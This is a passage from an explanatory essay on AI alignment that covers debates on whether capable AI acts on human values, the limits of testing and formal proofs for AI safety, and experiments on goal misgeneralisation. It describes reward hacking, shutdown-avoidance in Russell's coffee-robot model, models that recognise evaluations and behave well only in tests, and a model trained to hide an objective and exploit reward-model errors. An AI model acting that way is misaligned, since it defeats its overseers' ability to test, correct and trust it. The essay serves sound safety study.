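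Bensinger's argument does rely on something like this jump. He was thinking of a "seed AI", a first version that improves itself until it is superintelligent. The final version would know exactly how its programmers should have written the first, but they have to write the first before the final one exists. By the time the system could give good advice, it would already have a goal and might have no reason to help.

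He gave three reasons to expect that intelligence would come first. More intelligence helps with nearly every goal, from winning at chess to curing a disease, while real benevolence helps with few. More people were working on making AI intelligent than on making it friendly. And a slightly more intelligent AI might help to build an even more intelligent one, whereas a half-good AI has no particular tendency to become wholly good.

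The contrast between intelligence and benevolence is convincing for an AI that has escaped human control, but less so for one whose makers can still retrain it or switch it off, because behaving well then serves nearly any goal it might have. Early versions should therefore cause fewer problems, but their good behaviour is also weaker evidence of good aims.

If AI improves gradually, developers don't have to get the first version right, and they can use each version to study the next. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* instead treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. On this view, a system that acquires it would start to think in new ways, and guarantees that held before might break. If that is right, we can learn rather little from faults found and repaired in weaker systems. Kruel's premise about noticing faults in time therefore depends on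 a forecast of how AI will develop, which can't be derived from a definition of intelligence.

### Bridges that don't fall down

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who helped write the 2015 research priorities, has remarked that nobody in civil engineering talks about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it building bridges. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the remark with approval in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he argues that fears of runaway AI are misplaced.

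The comparison with bridge building can support two different claims. The first is that competent engineers get safety without special effort, because a bridge that falls down doesn't work as a bridge. The second is that engineers should treat safety as part of the job, and have failed at the job if they leave it out. The second claim can be true even if safety is extremely hard to achieve.

Bridges themselves fit the second claim better. In 1940, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the US state of Washington carried traffic for four months, then shook apart in a moderate wind. Engineers afterwards had to learn to study how wind makes long bridges move, and bridge builders now do this routinely. To a layman, sound bridges may seem to follow simply from knowing how to build bridges, because that skill now includes so much knowledge about collapse.

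The comparison also makes AI look better than it is in one respect. A collapsed bridge stops carrying traffic, so its safety and basic function fail together, but an AI can keep doing its measured task very well while doing something its makers never wanted, as with the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to collect it again.

Russell clearly doesn't think that a capable system is bound to work as intended. In an essay on the future of AI, he describes a standard model in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He predicts that this model will become increasingly untenable in real-world applications because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly. His alternative is a machine that is uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to be more deferential and easier to control. He would have little reason to propose this if making the standard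 model more capable were enough to ensure that it worked as intended.

Pinker uses both claims. He holds that correctness comes with competence, because the ability to balance conflicting goals and interpret what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, not a separate feature that engineers might forget to add. Bensinger's distinction between knowing and aiming applies directly to this claim. But Pinker also expects engineers to develop AI gradually, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. Here he relies on work that people have to do, so his conclusion depends on how good the tests are.

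Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has mostly made the second claim. In a public debate with Russell and others in 2019, he said that one would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. In 2024 he compared worries about controlling superintelligence to demanding in 1925 that someone make transatlantic jet travel safe. He argued that decades of careful engineering made jet airliners very safe. This is a reasonable case for patience as long as early failures are small enough to learn from, but it gives no reason to think that a capable AI is safe before anyone has done the engineering.

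Russell answered LeCun in 2019 with a simple mathematical model of a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. If there is any chance that a person will switch the robot off first, and it can prevent this, then preventing it is part of the best way to fetch the coffee, even if nobody has given the robot an instinct for self-preservation. A designer could add a safeguard against this outcome but would still have to foresee the others, so it doesn't help much to say that only a stupid designer would leave out the safeguards.

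The Foresight Institute's *Do we need Friendly AI?* (2009) makes the "part of the job" claim without acknowledging how much this concedes. The essay criticises the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It argues that since no human wants this, anyone who built such a machine would have designed it incompetently. It concludes that people should drop the subject of friendliness and work out how to build competent AI, which would understand what they want and do only things whose effects it understands.

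The essay's own example is the United States government. The founders wanted a system that would promote the general welfare, but on the essay's account they built one that maximises votes, because they assumed that a vote-maximiser would do what they wanted. The essay calls the resulting system incompetent, yet it is very powerful and evidently good at producing politicians who win votes. "Incompetent" here is a judgement on the design, so the example shows a capable system that does not work as intended, which is what the argument from competence is supposed to rule out.

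Loosemore responded similarly when a reader asked what would happen if someone built an AI without empathy. He compared this to designing a bridge without even trying to use materials that could hold a person's weight. He found such cases uninteresting because any fool can design a failure. His opponents, though, were mostly worried about designers who try but fail.

Bundy (2016) argues in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* that any threat comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these endanger individuals but not humanity as a whole. Dumb machines can surely hurt people. But a machine that maximises profit and understands the law well enough to evade it would not become safer by understanding it better.

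### What language models changed

For most of this dispute, no AI could discuss what people value. By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could give sensible answers to a wide range of moral questions and explain why a dopamine drip is not what people mean by happiness.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should change how people see MIRI's earlier warnings. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had stressed how hard it would be for people to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as they would. GPT-4 comes fairly close to being such a function, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask for a judgement. Barnett therefore thought that this part of the problem had turned out to be easier than they had suggested, although he did not claim that the rest was solved. Nor did he accuse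 MIRI of predicting that a superintelligence would misunderstand human values.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that he had misunderstood the main problem. Yudkowsky distinguished between getting human values into an AI's model of the world, which helps it predict what people will say and do, and getting them into its preferences. He said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. On this account, GPT-4's answers are unsurprising because a system that learns to predict human writing will learn a lot about what humans value.

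The reply is accurate about the core of MIRI's position. In his 2006 email, Yudkowsky had already rejected the idea that an AI would read its own code and hand it back if the code did the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." Bensinger's answer to Loosemore also assumed that the machine would understand human values. Both of them would expect a language model to understand those values and say so.

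But Barnett has a point about timing. In the same email, Yudkowsky assumed that nobody would correct the smiley-face AI until it was superintelligent, when it would be too late. Bensinger warned that a seed AI might not be sophisticated enough to understand what its programmers meant by telling it to follow their true meaning. Language models understood much of this while people could still switch them off, retrain them and ask them for help. Developers now use such models to grade other models' answers in training, which is one way of using Barnett's function. Bensinger's claim that good advice would come only after the crucial design choices looks weaker than it did in 2013.

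A model that judges outcomes well may still be a poor target for training. GPT-4 can judge the cases people normally describe to it, but a system that searches very hard for the highest score may find cases that GPT-4 scores wrongly, just as Yudkowsky's AI finds the smileys. How much this matters depends on how hard the system searches and whether anyone checks what it finds.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated their side in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers who train a model reward its behaviour but don't choose the preferences that produce it. They compare this to evolution, which left us with a taste for sweetness because sweet food gave our ancestors energy. We now make sweeteners that contain no energy. Most people who learn why they like sweet things still use sweeteners, so knowing the original "purpose" of a preference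 need not change it.

The comparison shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a liking for another. It is weaker evidence of how often AI developers will get this result. Evolution could not look ahead, inspect the humans it produced or retrain them when they began to make sweeteners, but developers can do all three with AI systems to some extent.

A more technical argument supports the same view without appealing to evolution. People in machine learning commonly assume that training produces a model that satisfies its stated objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argues that it fails in realistic conditions. The network may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour exactly (approximation error). The training examples are only a sample of the cases it will meet (estimation error). The training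 algorithm may stop at weights that are not the best available (optimisation error). These errors would remain even if the developers had written the objective perfectly.

Defenders of the argument from competence could accept all this. A model that departs slightly from its objective may make only occasional, harmless mistakes, and Maier and colleagues' general argument allows for departures of many kinds and sizes. Yudkowsky worries specifically about departures that leave a system's skills intact but direct them at something other than its objective.

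Both sides can now accept that a powerful AI would know what people want. They still disagree about the third premise, that an AI with this knowledge will act on it unless it has a serious fault. For today's systems, the question is whether training a model to understand people and rewarding it for helping them also gives it the aim of helping them, and whether it would keep that aim where nobody can correct it. More conversations with a model about human values won't settle this, because both sides expect it to give good answers.

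## What tests and proofs can establish

A test can help decide between two explanations of a system's success only if they predict different results. Under Bayes' rule, an evaluator multiplies the prior odds of the two explanations by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is close to 1, the result barely changes the odds, however impressive it looks.

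### What one success is worth

Take again the chatbot whose makers want truthful help but reward answers that users like. It may have come to aim at the truthful help they want or at the proxy, pleasing the user. On ordinary questions, the two aims lead to much the same answers, because users mostly approve of answers that are true. Suppose a truthful chatbot would get 95% of the questions in an exam right and a pleasing one 93%. If the evaluator starts by thinking the two equally likely, one right answer raises the probability that the chatbot is truthful to

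(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.93) ≈ 0.505

or from 50% to about 50.5%.

Asking more questions helps, but only slowly. If the chatbot gets 950 out of 1,000 right, the odds are about 30 to 1 that it is truthful. But this calculation assumes that a pleasing chatbot would score exactly 93%, which nobody could know in advance. If a slightly more skilful pleasing chatbot would also score 95%, the evaluator's probability that the chatbot is truthful would still be 50% after the exam, even if the exam were ten times as long.

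The evaluator could instead have users confidently state a false belief and ask the chatbot whether they are right. Suppose a truthful chatbot corrects them 90% of the time and a pleasing one 10%. One correction then raises the probability that the chatbot is truthful from 50% to 90%. If the two answers are independent, a second correction raises it to almost 99%, so two of these questions can distinguish the two kinds of chatbot better than the thousand ordinary ones.

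The evaluator has to think of the right alternative explanation for a system's behavior. For example, a chatbot that aims to please its makers, rather than its users, might correct users just as an honest chatbot would.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. A network could accept any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, or it could also require that no bracket closes before one has opened. Every training string was valid under both rules or invalid under both, so either rule would earn a perfect score. All 270 networks reached at least 99% on new strings of the same kind.

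Li and colleagues then tried 1,000 strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order. The rules give opposite answers for these strings. One group of networks accepted nearly all of them, as a network that only counted brackets would, and another rejected most of them. Networks with the same design could end up in different groups because their random starting weights differed.

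A small third group of networks classified the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. That rule would have misclassified half of the invalid strings in the ordinary test, so these networks must have used a better rule there and switched only when the strings changed. An evaluator who had the ordinary scores and had thought of both counting and nesting would still have had no reason to suspect the first-bracket rule.

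### How much a clean record is worth

Tests can also be used to estimate how often a system fails, whatever it is aiming at. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a system passes n trials without a failure, a 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a higher rate than this would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record.

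After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could therefore fail 30,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test. This may be acceptable if a failure is a clumsy sentence, but not if it is a deleted database. To halve the bound, the evaluator has to double the number of clean runs.

Testing cannot practically show that software is as reliable as aviation requires. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, and a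 single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

The requirement is more reasonable than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a similar one for critical aircraft systems, a failure rate of one billionth per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure in a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

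Both papers consider ways around the problem, such as tracking how reliability improves as engineers remove bugs and then extrapolating. In Butler and Finelli's main example, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If this trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures get fixed early, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so an engineer who wants to rely only on a record of failure-free running has to restart that record after each repair.

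Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The same problem may also affect AI models used to check one another, especially if they were trained on similar data.

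Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should conclude from a clean record. By their formula, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will last another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a test is the only evidence of a system's reliability, a system that runs for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million must already more or less believe, before the test, that the system will last that long.

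This belief would need evidence, such as the record of the team that built the program. Littlewood and Strigini use a similar formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), for the chance that a method will succeed again after succeeding in all n previous attempts. After ten successes in ten attempts, the formula gives 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. They thought even this was probably optimistic, since the next product is never quite like the previous ones.

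Butler and Finelli noted that testing can establish a very low failure rate if a system handles inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. For example, if a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.32 years. AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers here because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. They could realistically do the three million trials needed to bound a failure rate at one in a million.

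But someone has to decide whether each run was a success. Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than the run. Judging a week's work by an AI agent is also much harder than judging the output of a flight controller. If the developers use another model as the judge and it misses half of the failures, the true bound is 6/n instead of 3/n. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, the clean runs put no bound on how often that kind happens.

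### When the next use differs from the last test

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are a random sample of future uses. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver having to step in. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided conditions stay the same. This is a little generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Conditions may also change, because people who get used to self-driving cars may drive more aggressively around them. The million miles would then no longer be representative of the traffic the car faces.

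Sometimes nobody knows which conditions matter. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes one such case. Layzell wanted a circuit of ten transistors that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which builds many circuits, scores them on real hardware, and makes new ones from the best. The score rewarded the right frequency but also any strong output, even noise, because evolution never got started without that extra reward.

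Ten of the 20 runs produced a circuit that oscillated within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well by acting as radios, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers, though they were not stable oscillators. Each measurement lasted about two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough for that long to earn a good score.

The radio circuits are an example of reward hacking, and a longer measurement would probably have caught them. Other circuits really did oscillate, but a few stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope Layzell used to observe them. A thousand more trials with the soldering iron plugged in would have made the record look better without revealing the problem. An engineer listing the design's assumptions would be unlikely to think of the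 soldering iron.

A test record also applies only to the particular trained model that was tested. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers with the same program and data, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The classifiers performed almost identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's rank on the standard test was almost useless for predicting its rank on the pixelated one.

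A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test. Some of these models may rely on features they shouldn't, and the test gives no reason to prefer the ones that don't. Misleading data is a different and more familiar problem. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Because the ink helped it score well, one would expect every model trained the same way to rely on it too.

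A developer can choose the copy of the model that does best on harder tests without losing any accuracy on the standard one. But passing those tests does not show that the model will still pass them after the developer retrains it, even with the same data.

The classifiers of 2020 were small by today's standards, and later results are mixed. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained language models of five sizes from nine new random seeds each and found that training was very consistent, apart from some outliers. This suggests that the seed often matters less for language models than one would expect from the image results. The models could still differ as the bracket networks did, in ways that appear only on inputs chosen to reveal them. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that because the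 seed alone can change a model's scores, researchers need stronger evidence before claiming that one model beats another.

One harder test may not be enough either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested each model on seven outside collections of sentence pairs. A model with 30 billion weights got 86.0% on one collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing would get 50%. Models that did better than expected on one collection sometimes did better on the others and sometimes did worse, with no clear pattern across models. The researchers used at most 128 training examples per model and studied only this task, so the numbers may not apply to today's leading models. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat success on one unfamiliar test as proof that a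 model has learned the task.

The most troublesome change in conditions is the move from testing to real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model studied would rate a transcript from a test as more test-like than one from real use about 83% of the time.

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but one that does can pass any number of trials. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which was not AI, recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. More tests of the same kind would only have produced more clean results. The two hypotheses, that a system behaves as intended and that it behaves well only in tests, both predict a perfect score, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Dalrymple and colleagues make this one of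 their main arguments for looking beyond tests.

### What a proof covers

Unlike a test, a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The best-known proof about a practical program concerns seL4, an operating system's kernel, the core that controls what all the other programs may do. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) specified the kernel's behaviour precisely and proved that about 8,700 lines of code follow the specification for all possible inputs, with a computer checking each step. The work on the proof uncovered 144 defects in the code, in addition to the 16 that testing and ordinary use had already found.

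For a program like this, a proof is better evidence than a clean test record because it rules out whole classes of error, such as writing data outside the memory set aside for it. But the proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development, for a program that is tiny compared with most operating systems.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions Klein and colleagues made, which were that the compiler, the processor, the start-up code and several hundred lines of low-level code all worked correctly. Later proofs dropped the assumption about the compiler for some processors, but they still had to assume that the processor worked correctly, because programs have to run on one. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's secrets. A proof that assumes the processor behaves as its manual describes cannot rule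 out such leaks.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product itself. They noted that other engineers have the same problem with their calculations but can allow for it with a safety margin. If a bridge has to carry 100 tonnes, engineers can build it to carry 300. Software has no obvious equivalent, because it usually fails on some odd combination of inputs rather than under too heavy a load.

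Neural networks are harder to prove things about than kernels, although not because their workings are secret. Every weight is available, and the arithmetic is simple. The trouble is that there is so much of it. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 internal units. A unit passes on a positive signal and blocks a negative one, so there could be as many as

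2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

combinations of open and blocked units. The method of Katz and colleagues rules out most of these without examining them one by one. They proved, for example, that in a defined region where another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, one of the networks always advises a strong turn to the right.

This is a useful guarantee because the five inputs have a clear meaning and aviation experts can say what the advice should be. But nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what counts as a picture of a cat, so for image networks researchers have mostly proved a weaker property called local robustness, which means that no sufficiently small change to a given picture will change the network's label for it. This doesn't show that the label is correct, and a wrong label will stay wrong under those small changes. By 2026, researchers could prove local robustness for some image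 networks with millions of weights.

Some researchers have started to prove things about Transformers by first working out how the networks do their task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 small Transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. When they understood a network's method better, they could write a shorter proof or prove a minimum closer to the network's actual accuracy. This is encouraging, but picking the largest number is an exactly specified task. There appears to be no agreed formal statement of what a proof of honesty would have to show, and no published proof that any leading language model has a property that broad.

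### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues think that proofs could nevertheless play a central part in AI safety. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model and safety specification correspond to φ and ψ in the theorem that Russell and colleagues described in 2015.

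They begin with the weakness of tests. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, they note, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The bridges are good evidence that theory helps, but weaker evidence for formal guarantees, because engineers made bridges safer by combining an imperfect theory with generous margins. Littlewood and Strigini thought software lacks such margins. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar to a margin by having the world model overestimate, where possible, what could go wrong. This would work well for a quantity such as the pressure in a tank, but it is less clear what it would mean to overestimate the effects of an essay.

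Critics have focused on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so it is only as good as the match between those symbols and the world. Proving that an AI will not help to harm anyone would require a model of things as complicated as the human body and accurate data about their current state, and he thinks neither is likely to be available soon. On this view, formal verification would leave the hardest problems in AI safety unsolved.

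The specification poses a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, and suggest that an AI could learn a specification, or a range of them, from data. But a learned specification is also a product of training, so it could fit every example its makers checked and still be wrong elsewhere. They would have to test it, subject to the usual limits of testing.

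The proposal could still be useful, since a guarantee can be worth having even if it covers only part of what people care about. It looks most promising where the relevant world is small and well understood, as with a controller that must keep a tank below a certain pressure, or an AI that writes programs to an exact specification. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, the world model would have to include those people, and the critics are probably right that nobody knows how to build such a model well enough to support a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues would reply that their assumptions are at least written down, where others can challenge them, whereas the assumptions behind a test are often hidden.

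### Estimating failures that no test has found

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, are trying to develop something between a test and a proof. They want to estimate how often a model will fail by studying its weights instead of waiting for it to fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one researcher's view of this work.

Examining how a system works might make it possible to estimate failure rates too low to measure by testing. Suppose a system receives a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it fails whenever the number is above 7. The failure rate is about one in 800 billion. An evaluator who ran the system a billion times would almost certainly see no failures, and could conclude only that the rate is below about three in a billion. Someone who looked inside the system and found the rule could calculate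 the true rate in seconds from the formula for the bell curve.

A real network has no written rule of this kind, and its numbers pass through many layers. ARC's best-developed method starts with figures that describe the inputs, such as their average and spread. It then calculates the corresponding figures for the first layer, uses those to calculate the figures for the second, and so on to the output. Tracking more figures at each layer usually makes the final estimate more accurate.

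The guiding principle is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's researcher illustrates this with the problem of finding the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 of 2³⁰ numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. A pollster would estimate the average score of all the numbers at 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator starts with an estimate of zero for every number, because there is no apparent reason why +1 should be more common. It then changes the estimate only for the 1,000 checked numbers, because one number's score doesn't seem to help predict another's. This gives an average of 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, which should be much closer to the truth.

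If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, sampling its behaviour in tests can underestimate how often it misbehaves in use, because the method relies on the tests being typical. An estimate calculated from the model's weights would not depend on how it behaved in the tests.

So far, ARC has succeeded mainly with untrained networks. For a fairly simple type of network with random weights, its method estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. But this result holds on average over random weights, and training makes weights very far from random. A method that estimates an average accurately may also still be inaccurate about how often a rare event happens. To detect a failure rate of one in a trillion, a method would need an error smaller than one in a trillion.

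A trained network contains structure that a method for random networks would miss, and ARC's researcher says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use this structure. It may be impossible to find in the finished weights, since most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled until its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore hopes to watch the structure form during training. Its methods would also need a description of real users' requests, which don't follow a bell curve, and a mathematical definition of the failure in question. ARC has spent little time on either so far.

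The estimates would not be proofs even if all this worked. They rest on assumptions such as "these two quantities are unrelated", which are reasonable until someone finds a relation. ARC answers that any such relation will have a reason, which one can then add to the estimate. This may be true, but for a dangerous model someone would have to find the reason before the model failed.

Li and colleagues' bracket networks are a more modest example of learning about untested behaviour by examining a network's components. Some networks had components that, on ordinary strings, consistently singled out the places where a bracket closed before one had opened. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings, so Li and colleagues could often predict their behaviour on those strings without testing it.

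But when Li and colleagues disabled the components to see their effect, some turned out to work against the nesting rule. The components reliably indicated the rule but did not cause it. That is enough for prediction as long as the components and the rule continue to occur together. To find this correlation, the researchers had to train many networks that had the same skill but followed different rules, then test each one on strings for which they already knew what either rule would do.

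## Experiments on systems with equal skill and different aims

A system that gives a bad answer may be unable to give a better one, or it may be able to and still not do it. Researchers usually can't tell which from the answer alone. They can look for conditions in which the same system does the task well. They can also check whether two systems that are about equally good at a task behave differently elsewhere.

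### A model that could write better code

OpenAI researchers used the first method on Codex, an early language model for writing computer programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), they call a model misaligned if it can give the answer the user wants and can tell that the user prefers it, but gives a different one. If the model can't give the wanted answer, they consider it incompetent instead.

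In the paper, a model counts as able to do a task if a better prompt or a little extra training gets it to do the task, or if it succeeds at another task that requires the same skill. The extra training must be much less than the original training, so that it brings out a skill the model already has instead of adding a new one.

In one experiment, Codex received programming exercises along with examples of code. Some examples were correct, and others contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs once too often. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger versions of the model. Telling Codex to write correct code helped only a little.

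Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 exercises after correct examples, but only 45 of those 60 after buggy ones. The 40 exercises it never solves may be too hard for it, but difficulty evidently doesn't explain its failures on the 15 it solves only after correct examples. Codex probably fails this way because its training rewarded it for predicting how a text continues, and in real files more bad code tends to follow bad code.

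This experiment compares a model with itself, so differences in capability between models don't affect the comparison. But the buggy examples might have confused Codex so badly that it could no longer write good code. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, since the public code Codex learned from is full of similar bugs. They also assumed, without testing, that Codex could easily learn to recognise an instruction to write correct code. Their case for calling Codex misaligned is therefore good but not conclusive.

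### The agent that ran past the coin

Codex's training signal differed from what its users wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a system can learn the wrong aim even when the signal is correct. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

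They then put the coin in random places. The agent was still good at getting past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, much as tanks and clouds always appeared together in the story about the Army's photographs.

Langosco and colleagues counted failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralisation, in which it reached the end without the coin. An overall score would mix the two, and it can also make the agent look better than it is. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin about 59% of the time, but a baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, because a character that runs through a level will often bump into the coin by accident. The trained agent's score therefore doesn't show that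 it had partly learned to look for coins. The small difference might come entirely from its skill at staying alive.

An agent that misses the coin might also have no aim at all. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to rule this out. Let τ be the path the agent takes in the new conditions. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little reward and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

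Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and p_device(τ) is its probability if the agent is following some fixed routine without a goal. Each is an average over the possible goals or routines, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand.

For example, suppose the agent comes to ten forks, where one branch always leads to the coin and the other to the end of the level. It takes the branch to the end all ten times. If every sequence of turns is equally likely for an agent without a goal, the probability of this path is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. Now suppose that the agent has one of the two goals, each equally plausible, and takes the branch that serves its goal 90% of the time. The probability is then

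½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

so the path is nearly 180 times as likely if the agent has a goal. Almost all of the 0.17 comes from the goal of reaching the end.

Such calculations are feasible only in very small environments, and Langosco and colleagues did them for a simple grid. Their further experiments on CoinRun suggested that the agent had learned to move right rather than to move towards the wall at the end. They also found that the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different proxies. It may therefore be too simple to describe such an agent as having a single goal.

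The agent's behavior in CoinRun was fairly easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would later collect them anywhere in the level. But in a maze game, where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner.

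To use these remedies, someone must suspect which two things the agent has confused. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, and the training gave no evidence of which.

The distinction also affects what developers should do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions and then scoring those outcomes. Better predictions would reduce failures of capability. But if the scoring is systematically wrong, better predictions could make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent would get better at bringing about the wrong result.

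### A model trained to conceal its aim

Moving the coin in CoinRun reveals an agent's aim. A language model's aim can be harder to identify, because the model can also give a false account of what it is doing. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a concealed aim, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the aim was.

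Developers train chatbots using reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer. Like any proxy, a reward model makes mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit these mistakes, whether or not this helped the user.

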